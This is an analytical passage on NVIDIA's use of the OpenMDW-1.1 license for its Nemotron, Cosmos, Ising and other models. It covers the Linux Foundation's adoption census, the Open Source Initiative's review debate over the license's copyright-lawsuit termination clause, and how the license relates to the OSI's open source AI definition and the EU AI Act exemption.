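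This interest helps explain which terms NVIDIA gave up. The company charges nothing for the weights, so a condition that makes a customer's lawyer hesitate brings in no revenue and may lose it a chip sale. The copyright trigger is less likely to deter customers, because few plan to sue over a model they use, and it gives NVIDIA some protection against those who do. Nobody at NVIDIA has described the decision this way, but the explanation fits the terms the company kept and dropped.

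None of the three licenses in the table requires users to run the models on NVIDIA's chips, but NVIDIA still has an advantage because it engineers the models for its own hardware. Its page for Cosmos-Reason2 describes NVIDIA's models as designed or optimized for that hardware and lists only two generations of NVIDIA chips as supported. Users may adapt the model for a competitor's chips, but they have to do that work themselves.

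Amanda Brock, who runs the industry group OpenUK, said in ITPro's *The Jensen Huang controversy overshadowed a major open source announcement at Nvidia* in November 2026 that NVIDIA and other companies that benefit from open source need to keep funding it. OpenMDW-1.1 cannot guarantee that funding. It protects people who already have a model from later changes to the terms, but NVIDIA can still choose a stricter license for its next model or decide not to release it.

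## Which models carry the license now?

NVIDIA has used OpenMDW-1.1 for models in the Nemotron, Cosmos and Ising families, three of the four named in its May plan. It had not used the license for the fourth, Isaac GR00T, as of the start of December 2026. NVIDIA released GR00T N1.7 under older terms before announcing the plan, and had not yet released its successor, GR00T 2. The company has also used the license for models outside the plan, such as its Alpamayo driving models.

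| Family | In the May plan? | License | Latest evidence (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | Yes | OpenMDW-1.1 for Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and others; NVIDIA's own licenses for some earlier models | September |
| Cosmos | Yes | OpenMDW-1.1 for Cosmos 3 | August |
| Ising | Yes | OpenMDW-1.1 | August |
| Isaac GR00T | Yes | NVIDIA Open Model License and Apache 2.0 for N1.7; none announced for GR00T 2 | November |
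| Alpamayo | No | OpenMDW-1.1 for the latest models | August |
| BioNeMo (biology) and Earth-2 (weather) | No | NVIDIA Open Model License and Apache 2.0, perhaps with exceptions | August |

### Nemotron, Cosmos and Ising

The clearest case is Nemotron 3 Ultra, a language model NVIDIA released on June 4, a week after the announcement. NVIDIA (2026) lists its license as OpenMDW-1.1 on the model card, and in September the model's page in NVIDIA's software catalog listed the same license. NVIDIA also applies separate trial terms to people who try the hosted model on its website instead of downloading it.

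Licensing is less uniform across the rest of the family. In mid-August, a table on NVIDIA's open source website listed OpenMDW 1.1 as the license for all of Nemotron 3. That may be too broad, since Nemotron 3 Nano and Nemotron 3 Super came out under NVIDIA's own licenses before the May announcement. The same row had a tick for data, although most Nemotron data is under other terms.

The Nemotron name doesn't reliably indicate the license of new models either. In late November NVIDIA released the weights of an image model, Nemotron-Labs-Image, for research and evaluation, according to *NVIDIA Releases Nemotron-Labs-Image Weights for Research* (Kowalski, 2026). If its license allows only those purposes, it can't be OpenMDW-1.1, which allows any use. NVIDIA might argue that its "Labs" models are research projects outside the family it meant. In its May announcement, NVIDIA named families without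 defining what belongs to them, so it is hard to say whether such a license would break the promise.

The Decoder's *Nvidia bets big on physical AI at GTC Taipei* reports that NVIDIA launched Cosmos 3 at its GTC Taipei conference and put the models on Hugging Face and GitHub under OpenMDW-1.1. Cosmos 3 launched in two sizes, Super and Nano, with a smaller Edge model to follow. The older Cosmos-Reason2 came with the NVIDIA Open Model License, so a robotics team that uses both models has to keep a guardrail on Cosmos-Reason2 but can remove it from Cosmos 3.

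For Ising, Dolan gave the OSI the example of Ising-Calibration-1.5, and NVIDIA's August table lists the whole family under OpenMDW 1.1.

NVIDIA has kept adding to these families. In October, *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (Briski, 2026) presented Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, Nemotron 3.5 Bolt and Cosmos 3.5. On December 1, NVIDIA announced Nemotron 3.5 Decision, a small model, and said that Nemotron 4 Super would follow in early 2027. All of these appear to fall under the May plan, but users still have to check each model's license.

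### Isaac GR00T

NVIDIA (2026) announced GR00T N1.7 on April 17, six weeks before the OpenMDW plan, and called it "open, commercially licensed". In *License not Apache 2.0 ?*, Hugging Face user hrayo712 asked why the model's GitHub page listed Apache 2.0 while its model card listed the NVIDIA Open Model License.

The most likely explanation is that Apache 2.0 covers the code on GitHub and NVIDIA's license covers the weights. The August table lists both licenses for GR00T, which fits this explanation. A company that reads only the GitHub page might think it had a plain permissive license, when the weights came with a guardrail condition and a promise to cover NVIDIA's losses. NVIDIA's *GR00T H N1.7*, the page for a medical model built on N1.7, also lists the NVIDIA Open Model License.

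The May promise covered only future releases, so none of this breaks it. GR00T 2 will be a better test of that promise. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), a November 9 post on NVIDIA's blog, introduced it as an open model that learns skills from human demonstrations and transfers them between different robot bodies. Jim Fan, NVIDIA's director of robotics, said the company would publish the weights of GR00T 2 and a smaller version, Turbo, as open source in December (Infobae, *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots*, 2026).

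Maldonado (2026) reported in *Nvidia abre el software de GR00T 2 para robots en diciembre* that NVIDIA had not announced a license for GR00T 2 by November 18. After its December 1 announcements, NVIDIA was still promising early access to the model soon, according to kv.by's *Nvidia представила ИИ-модели Nemotron 4*.

GR00T 2 is plainly a future release in one of the four families, so NVIDIA's plan calls for OpenMDW-1.1. Fan's words "open source" don't confirm that license, because NVIDIA also called N1.7 open. Docca writes that Foxconn is applying GR00T 2 to server manufacturing and that Siemens is evaluating it for industrial uses. Both companies would have to cover NVIDIA's losses from lawsuits over their robots under the Open Model License, but not under OpenMDW-1.1.

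The Linux Foundation's August census, described below, lists robotics among the fields that NVIDIA's OpenMDW releases cover. This could refer to Cosmos models for robots, or to a GR00T release that NVIDIA's family table did not reflect.

### NVIDIA models outside the plan

Alpamayo was not in the May announcement, but NVIDIA's August table lists it under OpenMDW-1.1. Dolan told the OSI that Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, had announced the license for the latest Alpamayo models. According to The Decoder, the 32-billion-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super is too large to run in the car. NVIDIA expects carmakers to use it to train smaller models that run on the vehicle's own chip, which OpenMDW-1.1 allows.

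The same table still listed BioNeMo and Earth-2 under the older licenses. Yet the census, about two weeks later, counted NVIDIA releases in weather and medicine. NVIDIA may have changed some terms in between, or a few models may have different terms from the rest of their family. Either way, a table with one row per family is too coarse to establish the terms of a particular model.

NVIDIA has done more than it promised in some areas and has yet to deliver in one. That is a fairly good record for six months, especially since the May announcement set no deadlines.

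### Other publishers

Arcee AI was the quickest to follow. On May 29, the day after the announcement, it moved its Trinity family (Nano, Mini, Large and Large-Thinking) to OpenMDW-1.1 so that one license would cover everything in a release. Dolan counted six Trinity models in August.

Arcee's choice of license could affect models beyond Trinity. That month the US Department of Energy named the firm as the first industry partner in its Genesis Open Models Initiative. The department and its national laboratories are building a model for scientific research, Genesis-Science-1, on Arcee's next generation of Trinity models. The foundation's blogger, cross, presents this as a sign of the license's growing importance, but describes the model only as "planned for open release". It will not be an example of adoption until someone publishes the weights with a license.

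Poolside, which makes models for software engineering, also chose version 1.1, for its Laguna S 2.1 models.

The other publishers in Dolan's submission used version 1.0:

- ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, for its entire Seed-X series of translation models.
- BAAI, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, for its small language model OpenSeek-Small.
- Hyper3labs, for a model called hyper3-clip-v0.5.
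- IBM and the Hartree National Centre for Digital Innovation in Britain, for SaltMarsh, a set of geospatial models.

Dolan knew of at least eight organizations that had used version 1.0, including the University of Luxembourg. This is evidence that people wanted a single license for model releases, but not that they wanted the copyright trigger, which did not exist yet.

IBM's use also looks modest for a company that helped write the license. The SaltMarsh model that Dolan linked to appears to be on an individual's Hugging Face account, not IBM's.

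### How the Linux Foundation counted

On August 31, the Linux Foundation published a census of models under either version of OpenMDW. It found 48 "distinct upstream model and release groups" from 12 publisher groups, in 36 technical and scientific fields. NVIDIA had 30 of the 48.

The foundation found these releases by searching model hubs, publishers' repositories, model cards, license files and announcements. It counted a release only if it could positively connect the weights to an OpenMDW license. An "upstream" release is one from the original publisher, not from someone who copied or converted it.

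NVIDIA offers Nemotron 3 Ultra in two formats, BF16 and the more compact NVFP4. Volunteers often convert popular models into other formats, for example to run them on a laptop, and other sites may host exact copies. A search of Hugging Face could therefore return many repositories holding versions of the same trained model. Counting each one would overstate how many publishers chose OpenMDW, because those who republish the model inherit the license NVIDIA chose.

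The foundation was right to leave out the copies if it wanted to measure how many publishers had chosen the license. But its census does not measure how much the models are used, because a model with a million downloads counts the same as one that nobody has tried.

License labels were another difficulty because they can differ from the license file in the repository. On Hugging Face, the publisher enters the label separately, usually in a few lines of metadata at the top of the model card that the site uses for its search filters. cross gives the example of OpenSeek-Small-v1, whose metadata has at times named another license while the license file contained OpenMDW-1.0. An automated search based on the label would have missed the model.

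The foundation relied on the license file, which is sensible because the file, unlike the label, contains the actual terms. But a user who saw the label first might have built a product on the wrong assumptions. If the two disagree, it is worth asking the publisher to correct one of them.

As of August 13, the SPDX License List included version 1.0 of OpenMDW but not version 1.1. Software tools use the list's standard short names to recognize licenses. Publishers of models under 1.1 had to use a custom name instead, which makes an automated count of those models less reliable.

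### Why 19 models became 30 release groups

Dolan wrote in the August 13 submission that NVIDIA had adopted OpenMDW-1.1 for "19 of its models". Eighteen days later, the census listed 30 NVIDIA release groups. The two numbers measure different things, so the difference does not mean that NVIDIA released 11 more models in that time.

A release group can contain several models or several versions of one, so 30 groups may well include more than 30 models. Dolan also did not explain how he reached 19, or whether he counted two sizes of the same model once or twice. On August 29, he told the OSI that the foundation had "identified additional uses of OpenMDW since the original submission" and had set up a public index to track them. Some of the increase therefore came from finding existing models. NVIDIA may also have released a few new ones, but the published figures do not separate new releases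 from earlier ones found later.

### How widespread is it?

NVIDIA published 30 of the 48 release groups, or 62.5%. The other 11 publishers account for the remaining 18, fewer than two each on average.

The foundation presents the census as evidence that adoption is "broader than the headline numbers suggest". This is true of subject matter, since the license has spread from language models to weather, chemistry and surgery, but less true of publishers. NVIDIA itself works in many of the 36 fields, so even the variety of subjects partly reflects the range of one company's research. If NVIDIA went back to its own licenses next year, most of OpenMDW's recent growth would stop.

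Eleven other publishers have adopted the license, more than a license with a single corporate sponsor would normally attract. Several of them chose version 1.0 before NVIDIA was involved. The foundation left out releases it could not confirm, so it may have missed some small ones.

The 48 release groups are a very small number compared with the whole field. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites Stanford's AI Index for a count of more than 5 million AI-related projects on GitHub by late 2025. Most of those are not trained models, so the figure gives only a rough sense of scale. The license also covers a limited part of NVIDIA's own output. In August NVIDIA reported more than 1,000 repositories on Hugging Face and more than 1,400 projects on GitHub under OSI-approved licenses. Some of the Hugging Face repositories will be further copies of the models in the 30 groups,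 but many have nothing to do with OpenMDW.

A fair comparison with Apache 2.0 and MIT would require counting the models under those licenses in the same way, with copies removed. Raw totals from Hugging Face would exaggerate the two licenses' lead because the site counts repositories, including many copies and fine-tuned versions of the most popular Apache and MIT models.

Dolan's list of adopters does not include the leading developers Mistral, Alibaba's Qwen team and DeepSeek, which use Apache 2.0 or MIT for major models, or Meta and Google, which wrote their own terms for Llama and Gemma 3. ByteDance is on the list, but only for Seed-X.

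A standard license saves time only for people who already know it. Lawyers at companies that use Qwen and DeepSeek don't yet have a reason to learn OpenMDW-1.1, but those at companies that use several NVIDIA models now do, and once they know it they can approve Trinity or Laguna quickly.

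## Does the license make a model open source?

A developer can put an open source license on something that is not open source. Suppose a company publishes a program under the MIT license but releases only the compiled version. The OSI has approved the MIT license, but few people would call the program open source, because nobody outside the company can see its source code.

An open source license does not by itself make an AI model open source. The OSI had apparently not ruled on OpenMDW-1.1 by early December 2026, and its approval would cover only the license. The OSI's definition of open source AI also requires the release of a model's training code and a detailed description of its training data. OpenMDW-1.1 does not require publishers to provide either.

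### The request to the OSI

The Linux Foundation called OpenMDW open source well before it asked the OSI to approve it. In June 2025, Behlendorf pointed out that the license's website used the term although nobody had submitted the text to the OSI. That year, White also wrote that the license supported the OSI's ten principles.

In the submission of August 13, 2026, Dolan affirmed that version 1.1 meets the Open Source Definition (OSD), and named four of its ten criteria in particular:

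- OSD 3: the license must let people change the work and distribute the result under the same terms.
- OSD 5: it must not discriminate against any person or group.
- OSD 6: it must not restrict anyone from using the work in a particular field, such as business or genetic research.
- OSD 9: it must not place restrictions on other software that people distribute along with the licensed software.

OpenMDW-1.1 plainly meets OSD 3, and it doesn't limit who may use a model or for what purpose. Many other model licenses fail because they set such limits. A RAIL license that bans medical advice restricts a field of use, and Meta's rule for companies with more than 700 million users singles out a group.

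The termination clause caused nearly all the difficulty. Josh Berkus said it even restricts use in an odd way, because nobody could use a legal-advice model under OpenMDW to prepare a lawsuit against the model's creator. He thought this was reasonable and no different in effect from a patent clause. The license ends only when someone files the lawsuit, though, so they could still use the model to draft the complaint beforehand.

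### Does the clause restrict "other software"?

Fontana suggested on the day of the submission that the clause might breach OSD 9. A term that takes away people's rights if they sue is a kind of restriction, and GPL developers had long treated it as one, which was among their reasons for thinking Apache 2.0 incompatible with GPL version 2. A model release also contains separate parts, and publishers often put the weights under one license and the code under another. A script in the release could therefore count as "other software" beside the weights, and a user who sued over the weights would lose their rights to the script. Fontana thought people might miss the breach because the same license covers both.

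Fontana compared this with the Server Side Public License (SSPL), which the database company MongoDB wrote. The SSPL seemed to require anyone offering the software as an online service to publish the source code of separate programs they used to run it. One of the main concerns about the SSPL was that it might conflict with OSD 9.

Dolan answered that the SSPL had the opposite problem because it applied to programs the licensor had never provided, whereas OpenMDW's termination clause applies only to what the publisher provided under the license. Users can ship a model alongside proprietary, GPL or any other code without affecting that code's terms. Ordinary software releases also combine code, documentation, build tools and test data under one license, and the OSD has never required a license to treat each part separately.

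Fontana mostly accepted this for a release that works as a unit. But he replied, in a message that Dolan quoted, that OpenMDW does not require the Model Materials to be packaged or built to work together. Fontana later pointed out that the table-conversion script in NVIDIA's Nemotron-Parse-2.0 could also cause the reverse problem. If the script contained someone else's code, that person could lose their rights to the model by suing over the script, even if they used the model for something unrelated. McCoy Smith pointed out that the ModelGo licenses, two other AI licenses under review at the OSI, define their licensed materials in much the same way, and asked whether Fontana had the same concern about them.

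Dolan has the better reading of OSD 9. The criterion's example is a license that requires every other program on the same disc to be open source, and OpenMDW-1.1 has no similar requirement. Fontana's reading would also disqualify licenses that the OSI has already approved. For example, the Open Software License 3.0 terminates entirely over a patent suit, and a developer could use it for a package of loosely related programs.

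Fontana came close to conceding this in a passage that Chestek quoted. He wrote that the bundling might not matter for OpenMDW-1.0, because of an unwritten principle that licenses can go very far to discourage patent suits. If so, the underlying objection is to the copyright trigger, and citing OSD 9 is an indirect way to raise it.

### Can the OSI refuse a license that meets every criterion?

On August 24, Dolan argued that the objections went beyond the OSD, because nothing in its text addresses which lawsuits may end a license, and that the OSI had approved some severe clauses before. The RealNetworks and Watcom licenses, for example, end entirely if the user brings any patent action against the licensor, even one unrelated to the software. People who think a license should not penalize copyright suits could propose changing the OSD for future submissions, but in Dolan's view they should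 not apply a new standard to a license already under review.

Fontana replied that the standard was not new. The OSI's published rules for license review require a license to conform to the OSD and also to "provide software freedom". If reviewers reach a consensus that a license does not provide software freedom, the OSI may in some cases reject it even if nobody can name a criterion that it breaks. Under the same rules, past approval of similar terms does not bind the OSI.

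In a later message, Fontana said this language dated to about 2019 and came about because skilled drafters had been arguing that the OSI had to approve any novel clause that did not clearly conflict with a specific part of the OSD. Dolan made a quite similar argument on August 24.

Fontana was right about the rules, but they do not define software freedom. Luis Villa had complained since 2019 that the OSI added the software freedom test without defining the term, which "invites exactly the sort of endless argument we see in this thread". Villa thinks values should play a part in license review, but nobody at the OSI can say what this one means, especially if it is supposed to differ from the Free Software Foundation's meaning.

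Smith said that anyone proposing such a test should explain how it applies to OpenMDW-1.1, the ModelGo licenses and future submissions, and whether it also applies to licenses unrelated to AI. Smith had already tested the best-known candidate, "freedom zero", the freedom to run a program for any purpose. In an exchange that Fontana quoted, Smith asked why ending someone's copyright permissions over a patent suit should be compatible with freedom zero if ending them over a copyright suit is not. Fontana agreed that this was a central part of the problem, but thought the objection was to a more general loss of software freedom.

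Joshua Gay, who manages open source work at the engineering association IEEE, thought Villa had gone slightly too far. He argued that software freedom has a standard formulation and a long tradition of interpretation, but that the OSI lacks an account of how it applies that tradition. Gay suggested working this out case by case, as common-law courts do. The board would add a line or two of reasoning whenever software freedom affected a decision, and could also explain important earlier decisions. This would help later applicants more than Dolan, whose case would be the first and so have no precedents to follow.

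Chestek came closest to describing a concrete failure of software freedom. In Chestek's scenario, every AI model is either proprietary or under OpenMDW-1.1, so an open source developer who wants to keep a claim against an OpenMDW model has to use a proprietary one or give up AI. Chestek argued that a license with this effect fails the open source ecosystem.

Berkus replied that if a hundred models used the license, a developer who sued over one of them could still use the other ninety-nine. The license's wording supports this. His reply is a little less reassuring for someone whose code is in a dataset that most model developers use, because that person might have a claim over many of the hundred, though they would still lose only the models they sued over.

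The rule about software freedom would be hard to apply here anyway, because it depends on consensus, which the reviewers had not reached by the end of August. Fontana, Chestek and Simon Phipps objected to the copyright trigger. Berkus called the clause "pretty fair", Smith saw no obvious reason to treat copyright suits differently from patent suits, and Maffulli supported Dolan.

Dolan and Fontana did agree that the OSI should not loosen its standard just because the license is for AI. Fontana said that a license for weights alone might deserve different treatment, but that OpenMDW also covers code and someone could use it for a program unrelated to AI. Dolan confirmed that the foundation wanted the OSI to apply its ordinary test for software licenses.

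### Where the review stands

The OSI's license committee makes a recommendation and the board votes on it. For example, the board accepted the committee's advice not to approve the Orivex Syscall License, which had many drafting problems and a submitter who had not responded to legal feedback (Open Source Initiative, *2025-12-19 Board Meeting*, 2025). Berkus, Smith and Piana were board members at that meeting. If they still are, their opinions on OpenMDW matter more than most, although messages on the mailing list are not official OSI positions.

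The discussion was unusually busy. The Open Source Initiative's *August 2026 Archives by thread* (2026) lists 102 messages between August 13 and August 31, most of them about OpenMDW. Under the process the Open Source Initiative described in 2021, a decision is normally due 60 days after submission, which here would have been October 12. The board acts no later than its next available meeting, but it can also defer the decision for another 30 days of discussion.

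The OSI had not decided on the license by the end of August, and it seems not to have approved or refused it by early December. A long review would not be surprising. The ModelGo licenses, described in the December 2025 minutes as the first "serious" open source AI license the OSI had received, were in their third revision at that time, and the mailing list was still discussing a resubmission of them in August 2026.

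Chestek suggested a compromise in which the OSI would approve only OpenMDW-1.0. That would leave NVIDIA's models under an unapproved license, because they carry version 1.1. Chestek also wanted the foundation to clarify the "solely responsible" paragraph before the OSI approved version 1.0.

If the OSI refused to approve OpenMDW-1.1, users would keep the permissions they already have. The refusal would mainly affect organizations that let staff use anything under an OSI-approved license without further review. They would have to assess OpenMDW-1.1 themselves, which would remove much of the convenience of a standard license.

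### What the OSI's definition of open source AI requires

The OSI published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) in October 2024. It says an open source AI system must give people the freedom to use it for any purpose, study how it works, modify it and share it. Permission alone is not enough for studying and modifying a system, so the definition also lists what the developer has to make available:

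- Parameters: the weights and other settings, under terms the OSI has approved.
- Code: the complete source code for processing the data, training the system and running it, under OSI-approved licenses.
- Data information: enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

The data information must cover all the training data, including any the developer cannot share. It must explain where the data came from and how the developer selected, labeled and filtered it. The developer must also list the data that other people can get, free or for a fee, and say where to get it.

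The OSAID does not require the developer to publish the training data itself. A hospital could train a model on patient records that it may not lawfully release, and the model could still qualify if the hospital described the records thoroughly. Critics of the definition think this is too lenient, because nobody outside the hospital could retrain the model on the same records.

OpenMDW-1.1 cannot supply any of this by itself, because it covers only what the publisher chooses to provide. Dolan said the drafters deliberately allowed partial releases, such as one without the code that prepared the training data. This is not unusual, since the MIT license doesn't require anyone to publish source code either.

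The OSI's decision on the license could still affect whether a model meets the OSAID. Suppose the Paris company published its translation model's weights, all its code and all ten million sentence pairs, with OpenMDW-1.1 as the only license. The code would not have an OSI-approved license, but the company could fix this by also offering the code under Apache 2.0.

### How open is Nemotron 3 Ultra?

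NVIDIA publishes far more components of its Nemotron models than most developers do of theirs. The table compares the main parts of Nemotron 3 Ultra's release with the OSAID's requirements.

| Part | What NVIDIA has published | Does it meet the OSAID? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Two formats, under OpenMDW-1.1 | Only if the OSI accepts the terms |
| Code and training recipes | Public, under Apache 2.0 | The license qualifies; the code must also be complete |
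| Data for later stages of training | Mostly public, under a Creative Commons license | Yes for the published part, if NVIDIA documents it well enough |
| Pretraining data | Large collections, under NVIDIA's restrictive data agreement | Possibly, because the OSAID asks for information and not for open data |

The restrictive terms on the pretraining data may not be a major obstacle. If the OSAID allows data that people have to buy from a third party, it probably also allows data that they can download but not redistribute. The requirement to fully describe all the data NVIDIA used is harder to meet. When NVIDIA introduced the Nemotron 3 family in December 2025, it promised to release the data it had the right to redistribute, which implies that it also used data it could not release. To meet the OSAID, NVIDIA would have to describe that data in detail for Ultra too.

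It would be premature, then, to call Ultra open source AI, but it is more open than the term "open-weight" implies. Researchers can inspect much of the training data and follow the recipes, which they can't do with a model released as only weights and a short manual. That openness doesn't come from OpenMDW-1.1, since NVIDIA could have published the same weights under the same license and kept everything else private.

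The OSI is still studying how recent models compare with its definition. In June, the Open Source Initiative (2026) announced a two-year fellowship with Duke University. The first fellow, Gabriel Toscano, is to analyze models released since the OSAID came out, such as Google's Gemma 4 family.

### The G7's labels

Calling a release like Ultra either "open" or "closed" leaves out most of the useful information. According to TechTarget, the G7 ministers explicitly rejected that choice in the framework they published on June 2, and they also criticized "open washing". TechTarget gives the example of publishers who advertise an Apache 2.0 license while keeping the weights, training data or training code private. A publisher could misuse OpenMDW-1.1 in the same way.

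Ultra is at least a good candidate for the "Open Weights AI" label, since OpenMDW-1.1 has no use restrictions that would limit it to "Weights Available AI". But an official who relied on the OSI's list would have to wait for the OSI's decision before treating the license as open source.

Qualifying as "Open Source AI" is harder, because NVIDIA would have to show that it could not share the training data it held back, not just that it preferred to keep the data private.

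### Does OpenMDW-1.1 qualify under the EU AI Act?

The labels are voluntary, but "free and open-source" has legal consequences in the European Union. The EU AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of these duties. They do not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or information for companies that build on the model. Those outside the EU, such as NVIDIA, also do not have to appoint a representative there.

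The provider still has two duties: to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and to publish a summary of the content it used for training. NVIDIA must therefore tell the public something about its training data even if it chooses OpenMDW-1.1, though the summary can be much less detailed than the OSAID requires.

To qualify for the exemption, a provider must release the model under a free and open-source license that lets people access, use, modify and distribute it. The provider must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The Act does not require OSI approval or the release of the training data, so a model can qualify for the exemption without meeting the OSAID.

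The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines explain the license test. A license does not qualify if it limits use to research or noncommercial purposes, forbids redistribution of the model, or requires a separate license once a user of the model has a certain number of users of their own. A license may still require people to credit the original provider or to share the model on the same or comparable terms. Meta's Llama licenses fail the test because of their user threshold.

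White wrote in 2025 that the Linux Foundation intended OpenMDW to be "fully aligned" with the Act's references to free and open-source licenses. White was describing version 1.0, before the copyright trigger existed. Neither the Commission nor a court appears to have considered version 1.1, but it probably qualifies as a free and open-source license under the Act because it grants all four permissions free of charge and its notice requirement is a form of credit.

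The only real doubt is about the copyright trigger, because someone could argue that a license does not freely allow use if a user can lose it by going to court. But the Commission's examples concern who may use a model and for what, and many established open source licenses have termination clauses of some kind. If the Commission accepted Apache 2.0, which ends a user's patent license if the user files a patent suit over the software, it would probably not refuse OpenMDW-1.1 for this reason alone. The guardrail and acceptable use conditions in NVIDIA's older Open Model License would be harder to defend under the same test.

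The license makes no difference for the most powerful models, because the exemption does not cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk once a developer has used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model. A common estimate of the total is six times the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word) times the number of tokens in the training data. Nemotron 3 Ultra uses about 55 billion of its 550 billion parameters for each token, so by this estimate it would exceed the threshold at roughly 30 trillion training tokens. Above that, NVIDIA would have to document the model for regulators and assess its risks under any license, unless it persuaded the Commission that the presumption was wrong.
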